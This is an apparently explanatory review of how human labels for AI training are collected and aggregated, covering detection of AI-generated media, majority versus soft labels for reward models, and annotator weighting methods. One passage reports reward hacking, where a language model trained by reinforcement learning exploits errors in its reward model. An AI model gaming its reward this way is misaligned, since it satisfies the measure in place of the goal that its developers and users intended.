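Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, try to work out together whether images and videos are AI-generated. In some posts, the poster already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the comments point to AI. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared these scores with the posters' answers for 285 posts, counting a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

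The community was right on 72.3% of the posts, while calling every post real would have scored 58.2%. The community called 55 of the 166 real posts AI-generated (33%) and missed 24 of the 119 AI posts (20%). Most of the image and video studies instead found a higher error rate on AI content. The difference may be because a community devoted to spotting AI attracts suspicious people.

The community grew more suspicious during the year that Elmas studied. Its odds of calling a real post AI-generated rose by about 16% a month, while its accuracy on AI posts appeared to improve at a similar rate. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed a steady shift in the kinds of errors the community made.

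Elmas also took majority votes among the comments that gave explicit reasons. These majorities were right on only 9 of 20 posts (45%) with three such comments, but on 23 of 27 (85%) with four or more. Nine of the 11 mistakes in the first group were real posts judged to be AI-generated. Elmas concludes that aggregation improves accuracy once enough people explain their reasoning. The samples are small, and one or two more independent votes could not raise accuracy from 45% to 85%, so posts that attract more explained comments may also be easier to judge.

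The commenters could read one another's comments, so their judgments were not independent. This can spread mistakes, but also decisive evidence. Counting separate votes would give the one person who found the original photograph the same weight as everyone else. Only 3.9% of the individual comments traced an image or video to its source, while 20.6% of the bot's summaries of discussions mentioned such a trace. Most of those summaries came from posts by people who did not know the answer, so they don't show how often a trace settled the 285 test posts.

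A small panel of experienced people did far better on text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five freelancers read 300 articles, half of them AI-generated. All five often used language models for writing, and their majority vote misclassified one article. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, and some had been paraphrased or "humanised" to make them harder to detect.

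Four other annotators, who never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They seemed unaware of this, rating their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. They also wrongly treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI and associated correct grammar with human authors, although the human articles contained more errors.

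The experts' majority vote was nearly perfect, but their individual accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%, averaging about 91%. One expert, who relied too heavily on informal language as a sign of human writing, missed 25 of the 30 plain o1-Pro articles and all 30 humanised ones. The other four usually outvoted this person. A majority vote of five independent judges with an average accuracy of 91% would get about two articles in 300 wrong, which is close to the panel's result. The nine AI judges that Kohli tested fell far short of the accuracy expected from independent judges.

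The Reddit community judged images and videos while the experts judged articles, so the gap between them may not be due to expertise alone. The comparison with the four less experienced annotators is better evidence, since both groups read the same 60 articles. But nine people is a small sample, and the experts' skill may not last. The annotator whose cue failed on o1-Pro had recognised at least 87% of the AI articles from the earlier models.

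### When the thing to find is rare

An annotator's accuracy on an item also depends on what else is in the queue. When the thing they are looking for is rare, people say "no" more often and miss a larger share of the cases. Researchers have documented this prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the share of cancerous "blast" cells in a set of white blood cell images affects crowds' labels. It first reanalyses laboratory data from students who were told what share of the images in each block showed blast cells. At a share of 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blast cells, and majority votes missed more as the crowd grew from one student to seven. At 90%, individual students called more than half of the normal cells cancerous, and this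 error rate also rose with crowd size. At shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds.

All the images came from the same set of 300, so the cells don't explain the difference. The base rate seems to have pushed p below one half for the rarer type. This would barely lower overall accuracy, because when blast cells make up 10% of the images, missing half of them makes only about 5% of all labels wrong. Annotators who check AI responses for a rare fault, such as an invented citation, may make the same kind of error.

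The team then tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images participants saw came from a separate set with known answers, and they received feedback on these. The team set the share of blast cells in the feedback set to either 20% or 50%, and asked for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

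When crowds of nine gave yes-or-no answers and 20% of the cells in their feedback were blast cells, they missed 28% of the blast cells. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%, so most of the bias passed into the models. Balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduced the crowds' misses even without balanced feedback.

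The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. For a stated probability s, the corrected value f satisfies

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β

Here α stretches or shrinks the probabilities, and β shifts them all up or down. The team estimated both numbers from the images with known answers. In the condition with 20% feedback, correcting each participant separately raised the individual miss rate from 35–40% to about 60%. Averages of the corrected answers were also too low. In one example dataset, about 75% of the images with an average between 0.29 and 0.43 showed blast cells.

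Applying the formula a second time, to the crowd's averages, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. With this second adjustment, larger crowds missed fewer blast cells, consistent with the jury theorem. The method requires items with known answers, as do the adjusted voting thresholds that Li and Hai tested.

### When people agree on the wrong answer

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and annotators may have to judge whether that reasoning is coherent. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in the reasoning influence later ones. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

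In the paper's example, a model works out how far a man runs in a week and writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick an earlier sentence that gives the distance.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, each with four options and one correct answer, so guessing would score 25%. They averaged 29%, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Participants averaged 37.8% on texts written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts written by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B average is below chance, which suggests that participants were following misleading cues.

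The most popular answer was correct on 40% of the questions, which is better than the average individual did and above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But each question already had 80 votes, so collecting more would probably not correct most of the other 60%.

Agreement among participants did not help to identify the correct labels. The most popular answer was right on 40% of all 50 questions. It was also right on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose it, so it must have been right equally often on the other 25. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they required more agreement, but the decline is uncertain because fewer questions remained at each higher level. Keeping only the 25 questions with the most agreement would have discarded half of the data without improving the labels.

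### Judging explanations instead of images

A reward model for AI-image detection has to compare explanations, which makes the task more like ordinary preference labelling. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a test set of about 3,000 items for this purpose. Each item has an image and two AI-written explanations of why the image is real or AI-generated. Annotators chose the first explanation, the second, "tie" or "both bad", using a rubric that covered invented details, missed distortions, relevance and logic.

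Two annotators judged the same 100 items and agreed on 68. When both named a winner, they agreed 98.3% of the time, which implies one disagreement among 58 to 60 items. Nearly all of the other 31 disagreements were about whether either explanation deserved to win, or whether two equal explanations were both good or both bad.

The response format therefore affects how noisy such a dataset looks. If the annotators had been forced to pick a winner every time, and had guessed on the remaining 40 or so items, they would have agreed on about 79% of the 100. No one could then have told from a single vote whether it was a guess or one of the roughly 60 firm judgements.

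The 98.3% measures agreement, and the annotators' preferences did not closely follow the accuracy of the models that wrote the explanations. GPT-4o correctly classified 92.3% of the images as real or AI-generated, but its explanations won only 33.1% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 78.9% correctly and won 94.3%. This mismatch was partly by design, because the rubric rewarded a well-formed argument whether or not its conclusion was right, and Yang and colleagues encouraged annotators to look past the one-word verdict. They also found that Gemini's longer, more detailed explanations were usually better. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour thorough explanations, including some that argue well for the wrong answer.

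## Averaging votes into soft labels

Averaging annotators' votes produces a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 equal to the share of annotators who preferred response A. A 3–2 vote for A becomes 0.6 and a 5–0 vote becomes 1, whereas majority voting gives both the same label. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count a tie as half a vote for each response. A hard label records only the winner, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes hard labels as the more common choice.

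The Bradley-Terry loss needs little change to accept a soft label q:

loss = −q × ln σ(z) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − σ(z))

Here z is the reward margin and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred. If q is 1 or 0, one of the two terms is zero and the ordinary loss remains.

### Averaging compared with training on every vote

Instead of averaging, a developer could enter the same pair five times, labelled A three times and B twice. The average loss over the five copies is

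(3 × (−ln σ(z)) + 2 × (−ln(1 − σ(z)))) / 5

which is the soft-label loss with q = 0.6. The two are equal at every margin, so averaging loses nothing that this loss could have used. It does lose the record of who cast each vote, which a developer needs in order to weight annotators by reliability. The methods also diverge when some pairs have more votes than others. Separate entries give a pair with six votes three times the influence of a pair with two, while soft labels give both pairs the same influence unless the developer weights them.

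A developer can also draw one of the votes at random each time the model sees an item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved that this gives the soft-label loss on average, although individual training steps are noisier. For a two-way choice where a share q of the votes favors one response, the draw adds a variance of q(1 − q) to the slope of the loss. This variance is zero when the votes are unanimous and largest when they are evenly split.

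The extra noise may help when votes are few. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each assigned to one of ten categories by about 50 people. They sampled 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and measured how well the classifiers predicted people's votes on new images. With five votes, classifiers trained on the averaged votes had a loss of 0.586, compared with 0.560 for those trained on random draws. Three versions of one-vote-at-a-time training beat averaging at all four vote counts. But each comparison used five training runs, too few for any single result to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

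These classifiers trained for 200 passes over the data, while Fang and colleagues trained their reward models for only one or two. In a run that short, a model trained on one vote per pair in each pass uses at most two of a pair's votes, so it seems safer to average the votes or include all of them.

### Five annotators, five different labels

Averaging votes is easy to confuse with other ways of producing a label between 0 and 1. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) discuss a five-point scale on which "A is better" counts as 1, "A is slightly better" as 0.75, "B is slightly better" as 0.25 and "B is better" as 0. If three annotators say that A is slightly better and two say that B is better, the five ratings are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0.

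| Method | Calculation | Label | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins 3–2 | 1 | No limit |
| Label smoothing | Majority label minus 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Median rating | Middle of the five ratings | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Average vote | 3/5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Average rating | 2.25/5 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The implied margin is ln(q/(1 − q)), which minimises the loss on this pair. Four of the methods put A ahead, but the average rating puts B ahead because two strong preferences for B outweigh three mild ones for A.

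Whether it is reasonable to use ratings as soft labels depends on what annotators mean by "slightly better". Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer response A. If ratings are unbiased estimates of that share, average ratings give the same expected loss as average votes, with less noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate.

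However, people may use the words differently. If two responses are identical except for a typo, everyone might call the clean one slightly better, which would give an average rating of 0.75 but an average vote of 1. The rating would then measure how large the difference is, rather than how many people prefer the clean version.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes label smoothing as an option for datasets with a single label per pair. Smoothing replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, where ε is a small number that the developer picks. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO, a relative of DPO, in effect gives every chosen response a soft label of about 0.62, combined with a different loss. Smoothing lowers the model's confidence by the same amount on unanimous and contested pairs, so it adds no information about which pairs are doubtful.

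### How averaging changes reward margins

On a single pair, training on a majority label for response A keeps increasing A's reward margin over B, however large the margin already is. Training on a soft label of 0.6 for A instead moves the margin towards 0.41, so if the reward model already gives A a margin of 1, the margin shrinks.

Conflicting labels across a dataset limit this effect. Suppose the data contain many pairs that the reward model cannot tell apart, and an annotator prefers A on each with probability 0.60. Averaging the votes implies a margin of 0.41. A majority vote of five annotators picks A on 68.3% of these pairs, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict that rate, which requires a margin of 0.77. The table gives the implied margins for other cases, where A is the correct answer.

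| Annotator accuracy (p) | Average vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −1.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 | 2.97 |

Collecting more votes makes the average more precise but doesn't change the margin it implies. Majority labels, however, imply larger margins as the panel grows. Near chance, taking the majority of three votes inflates the margin by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for five votes and 2.5 for nine.

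In the first row, most annotators get the item wrong, and every method gives the margin the wrong sign. The averaged margin is about half the size of the one from a majority of five, so averaging makes the error less confident but doesn't correct its sign. A model used only to pick the better response makes the same mistake either way. When the annotators are unanimously wrong, averaging doesn't reduce confidence either. Averaging and majority voting would give the same label to the 633 generated clips that all five reviewers called real in the video study by Liang and colleagues.

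A soft label records the share of annotators who chose A, which can differ greatly from the probability that A is correct. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A, and each is independently right with probability 0.60. The lead of 20 votes gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 that A is correct, yet the soft label is still 0.6. That may be exactly what the developer wants the model to learn about a matter of tone. But if the question is whether a citation is invented, 0.6 understates the evidence for A, provided that each annotator really is right more than half the time and the votes are independent.

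A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent a 60–40 split among annotators only as a small difference between two scores. Fang and colleagues therefore also train models that predict a spread of rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward functions, and the share of them that scores one response above another should match the share of annotators who prefer it.

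### The cost of majority labels in theory

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out how much worse a model does when it learns from majority labels instead of all the votes. They represent each item as a list of numerical features x and give it a score θ·x, where θ is a list of weights. Each of m annotators independently chooses the first of two labels with probability σ(θ·x). If x is the difference between two responses' features, the score is a reward margin and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

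The direction of the weight vector determines how much each feature counts relative to the others, and therefore which response scores higher, while its length determines the size of the margins and therefore the model's confidence.

Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the weights from n items. One fits a logistic regression to all n × m votes, and the other fits it to the n majority labels. The table gives their results, without constant factors, for normally distributed features and a large number of items.

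| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model: variance in direction | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Correct model: size of margins | Correct | Too large by about √m |
| Wrong model: variance in direction | Stops falling as m grows | Falls as 1/√m |
| Wrong model: size of margins | Error does not grow with m | Too large by about √m |

If the model is correct, going from one annotator per item to 16 cuts the variance in the estimated direction to 1/16 when the regression uses every vote, but only to roughly 1/4 when it uses majority labels.

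A majority label gives little information about how strongly people agree unless the vote could have gone either way. With 100 annotators, an item that 70% of people would label A almost always gets the majority label A, and so does an item that 95% would label A. Only the vote shares distinguish the two. If m is the number of annotators and p is the share of people who would label an item A, the majority is uncertain only when p is within roughly 1/√m of one half, which is true of about 1/√m of the items. For the rest, the majority label shows which side of one half p is on, but almost nothing about how far away it is.

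The margins are inflated for the same reason as in the earlier table. The regression fits how often the majority chooses A, and that rate is further from 50% than one person's rate. Cheng and colleagues also proved that majority labels alone are not enough to correct this, because many people with a weak preference can produce the same labels as a few people with a strong one. To recover the true margins, a developer must also know how many people voted and how their choices depend on the margin.

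#### When the model is wrong

In this theory, a model is wrong if it assumes the wrong curve between the margin and the votes, which is likely in practice. If some annotators are more consistent than others, their curves differ in steepness, and the average of those curves is not logistic. Occasional random clicks on obvious pairs also change the curve's shape.

A regression on all the votes fits vote shares at every margin, so if the assumed curve is wrong, extra votes on the same items cannot remove the resulting errors, though more items still reduce the variance. Majority labels depend mostly on vote shares near 50%, where even a badly shaped curve passes through the right point, so the direction they give keeps improving as m grows. With enough annotators, majority labels therefore give the better direction, although their margins are still too large.

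This advantage does not extend to below-chance items, which mislead most annotators. The theory assumes that every annotator is more likely than not to favour the response with the higher true score, which is false for these items. It also assumes that votes are independent once the features are known, which is false when annotators share a distraction that the features do not capture.

#### When most items are near chance

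The gap between the two methods also depends on how common near-chance items are. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β: the share of items whose p lies within a small distance ε of one half is proportional to ε^β. A small β means that near-chance items are common. With majority labels, the variance in direction then falls as

1 / m^(1 − β/2)

At β = 1, which covers the normally distributed features in the table, this is 1/√m. As β approaches zero, it approaches 1/m, the rate for all votes. If β is above 2, the variance rises with more annotators, because majority voting makes the labels so clean that logistic regression becomes unstable.

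If a preference dataset consists mostly of hard pairs, training on majority labels should make the learned direction only slightly less accurate. It would still inflate the margins by about √m, so the main reason to average votes on such data is to avoid overconfidence.

### Tests on images

Cheng and colleagues first tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, each labeled by 39 crowdworkers. They repeated the experiment 100 times with between 1 and 35 labels per photograph. Using every vote gave clearly better accuracy and calibration than using majority labels, though more labels reduced the classification error of both methods.

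The two methods differed little on CIFAR-10H, which the team split into ten yes-or-no problems. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and on those the methods coincide. The team then kept only images on which annotators agreed at most 90% of the time, which left 441 images for the category they tested. On these, using all votes again gave lower error.

These tests scored predictions against the annotators' own votes, so they cannot show whether either method is better at handling mistakes that most annotators share. If most crowdworkers mistook a Grosbeak for a Bunting, a model that made the same mistake would score well.

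Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H to compare label types, using all the votes on each image. In the table, calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column is the correlation between the model's uncertainty about each image and the annotators' disagreement about it.

| Training label | Accuracy | Calibration error | Match with human uncertainty |
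|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 7.0 points | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 6.0 points | 0.21 |
| Soft label | 86.9% | 1.9 points | 0.39 |

The gap in accuracy is about as large as the variation between training runs, while the gap in calibration is many times larger. Label smoothing removed little of the calibration error, and models trained with it matched human uncertainty less well than models trained on majority labels. This fits its design, since it softens the label of a blurry cat as much as that of a clear ship.

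### Tests on reward models

Fang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of soft and majority labels for reward models. They trained Llama models of three sizes on both kinds of labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM's labels come from ten existing reward models instead of human annotators. The table gives eight of the comparisons on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with one response designated as better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

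| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
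| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and a better Brier score in six. On MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy for the two smaller models and lower accuracy for the largest, and the smallest soft-label model did worse than guessing. The tables have no error bars, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On PPE-P, a second benchmark based on human preferences, the same eight pairs of models differed in accuracy by no more than about two points.

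The better Brier scores are more persuasive because RewardBench is a hard test for soft labels. It treats one response in each pair as correct, so a model that gives that response a 60% chance scores worse than one that gives it a higher chance. Models trained on soft labels did produce smaller margins in these experiments, as expected from the arithmetic, but they still usually scored better, probably because they made fewer confident mistakes.

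The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a language model. They judged the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, instead of human judges. When they generated up to 64 responses and kept the one with the highest score, soft and majority labels did about equally well. During reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the majority-label reward model quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

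Margin size could explain part of this contrast. Picking the best of 64 responses depends only on their order, so doubling every score doesn't change which one is picked. Reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model from each score, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty. A fair test would first rescale the two reward models' scores to the same average margin.

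Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with an even split, so their comparison did not test a potential strength of soft labels. A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to give the two responses equal scores, which a majority label cannot do. Liu and colleagues found that replacing some training pairs with ties, while keeping the total number of pairs the same, improved reward models up to a point.

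Another approach keeps the hard label and uses the vote split to adjust the loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each pair and calculated a term m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. They then trained the reward model with

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

so that it has to separate the responses further when the votes agree. A 3–2 split would give m = 0.2. The direction always comes from the original label, so a wrong label stays wrong, and the loss on a contested pair still pushes the margin up without limit.

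Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 test pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the extra term raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a vote split is most informative about preferences when there is no single correct answer for annotators to get wrong.

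Other recent comparisons have mixed results. *ADPO* (2025) tested versions of DPO in 12 simulated scenarios. Hard labels did better in seven, including most of those with heavy noise, and soft labels did better in five, including most of those where the test data differed from the training data. However, in the most severe heavy-noise scenario, the soft-label version of the paper's own method scored 0.725 and the hard-label version scored 0.675. A 7–5 split with exceptions like this one is weak evidence for a general rule.

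Hard labels outperformed soft labels more clearly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a study of reward models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, the team had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times and based the soft label on how often it succeeded. Soft and hard labels performed about equally well on the raw data, but hard labels were substantially better after the team filtered out unreliable labels.

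The paper's explanation is that many correct steps had soft labels below 1 because the model made a mistake later in the solution. The same can happen with human votes on a factual question. If two of five annotators misread a correct answer, their errors lower the soft label as if the answer itself were uncertain, and the reward model learns to give it too small a margin.

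## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Reliability weighting gives more accurate annotators more influence, unlike majority voting and averaging, which count every annotator equally. The developer first has to estimate each annotator's accuracy, usually from the same votes that are being aggregated, and these estimates are least reliable when most annotators are close to guessing.

### The ideal weight

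Suppose that responses A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and that annotators err independently. An annotator with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule is to give each annotator the weight

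weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

and to choose the response with the larger total.

| Annotator accuracy (p) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

An annotator with 0.90 accuracy outvotes two annotators with 0.60 accuracy, whose weights add up to only 0.81. When those two disagree with the more accurate annotator, the odds are 4 to 1 that the more accurate annotator is right. It takes six annotators with 0.60 accuracy to outvote this one. A simple majority vote of the original three would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the most accurate annotator alone.

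Weights proportional to accuracy would not achieve this, because two annotators with accuracy 0.6 would together outweigh one with accuracy 0.9. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators and weighted their votes by a running reliability score. This barely improved on majority voting, while the Dawid-Skene method described below recovered the correct labels much more often.

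An annotator who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Annotators who recognise one kind of item more easily than another need a separate weight for each answer. In the earlier example of subtle AI content, annotators flagged 45% of AI items and 20% of real ones, so a flag adds ln(0.45/0.20) = 0.81 in favour of "AI-generated" and the absence of a flag subtracts 0.37. Two flags out of five give a total of +0.50, which is why a threshold of two flags did better there than a majority vote.

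### Dawid-Skene on a small table of votes

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate accuracy from votes alone. Annotators who often side with the consensus get more weight, which changes the consensus, which changes the weights again. In a simplified version with one accuracy per person, the steps are:

1. For each pair, set the probability that A is better to the share of votes for A.
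2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their votes were right.
3. Convert the accuracies to weights, add up the weights for A and subtract those for B. If the result is S, the new probability that A is better is 1/(1 + exp(−S)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The table applies these steps to five annotators and six pairs. The last four columns give the estimated probability that A is better.

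| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dee | Eli | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 | B | B | A | A | B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | A | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1 |

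Ana's votes have starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 of being right, so her estimated accuracy is 0.70. Ben votes exactly as she does, so his is also 0.70. Cai and Dee get 0.60, and Eli gets 0.53. On pair 6, Ana and Ben have a combined weight of 1.69, against 0.94 for the other three, so the label changes from B to A in the first round even though B won the vote 3–2.

The new label raises Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracies further, to 0.83 in the second round and eventually to 1, while the other three annotators end at 0.5. The algorithm has therefore rated two annotators as perfect and three as no better than chance, based on only six pairs.

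That conclusion could easily be wrong. If all five people had guessed on every pair, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least two of them voted identically on all six. Two annotators who follow the same misleading cue would also vote alike, and the algorithm would give them the same perfect scores.

The full method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of every possible vote for every possible correct answer. It can therefore describe someone who rarely misses a good response but often approves a bad one. It also estimates how common each correct answer is. For a candidate answer t, the probability after seeing the votes is proportional to

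(share of items with answer t) × (probability of annotator 1's vote if t is correct) × (probability of annotator 2's vote if t is correct) × …

The number of free parameters in an annotator's confusion matrix grows quickly with the number of possible ratings, and reaches 20 with five ratings. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) proposes a model for combining the ratings of AI judges that uses the order of the rating scale to reduce this to five. Ahn also proves that the gain from weighting judges instead of averaging them grows with the differences in their reliability. If all annotators are about equally close to chance, even perfect weights help little.

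### Item difficulty

Dawid-Skene assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on all items with the same correct answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption in 2009 with a model called GLAD. It gives each annotator an ability α and each item a positive number β, which is small for hard items. The probability of a correct vote is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−α × β))

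so the ideal weight ln(p/(1 − p)) is simply α × β. An annotator with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer.

A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues had 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio as 25 good annotators to one bad, but majority voting would then make almost no errors. The reported error rates fit 25 bad annotators to one good.)

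Dawid-Skene did worse than GLAD because it weighted annotators by their average accuracy across all the images. The good annotators were right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%, which implies a weight about three times as large for the good ones. On the hard images, where the weights matter, the good annotators' weight should have been 18 times that of the bad ones.

On real data, Whitehill and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine "Duchenne" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78.1% of the images, and majority labels matched them on 71.9%, a difference of ten images. Labelling every smile "not Duchenne" would have matched the experts on 63.8%.

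### Annotators who do not try

Some crowdworkers click through a task as fast as they can. If three of five annotators always pick the first response, they decide every majority label. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model designed for this problem. MACE assumes that, for each item, an annotator either gives the correct answer or "spams" by answering from a fixed habit that ignores the item. It estimates how often each annotator spams and which answers they tend to give when they do.

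Votes that match a person's habit then count for little. Suppose an annotator tries on only 20% of pairs and picks A on the rest. A vote for A multiplies the odds of A by only 1.25. A vote for B would make B certain, because in the model people who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. On hard pairs it is plainly false, since a careful annotator can be close to chance, and MACE cannot distinguish that person from a careless one.

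On a task in which crowdworkers decided whether one sentence follows from another, MACE labelled 93% of items correctly, compared with 90% for majority voting. Its accuracy rose to up to 98% when it labelled only the 75% of items for which its confidence was highest. Its estimates of annotators' trustworthiness correlated with their true accuracy at up to 0.91, compared with 0.78 for how often each annotator agreed with the others.

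### Pairwise comparisons and the spectral method

Neither GLAD nor MACE uses the fact that preference labels compare two responses. Crowd-BT, published by Chen and colleagues in 2013, adds annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. If η is an annotator's reliability and r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, then

P(annotator picks A) = η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A)

When an annotator's reliability η is 1, the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry, and when η is 0.5, the annotator is guessing. Picking the worse response lowers an annotator's estimated reliability more when the scores are far apart than when they are nearly equal. If two pairs share a response, votes on one pair also help estimate the scores in the other. This helps when people rank a fixed set of items, but much less when each response appears in only one comparison.

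Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used a faster approach that Parisi and colleagues had developed in 2014. Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If each response is better equally often and errors are independent, the covariance between two annotators' votes is

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

which is how often they agree minus how often they disagree. A table of these covariances for every two annotators therefore depends on one number per person, 2p − 1. The table's leading eigenvector, the single set of numbers that best reproduces it, gives estimates of these values up to a common scale, and the method uses them as weights. An annotator at 0.9 gets four times the weight of one at 0.6, compared with 5.4 times under the ideal rule.

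Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, with 100 crowds of each size. The annotators compared short clips of a simulated walking robot, and most had error rates between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew with the differences between annotators.

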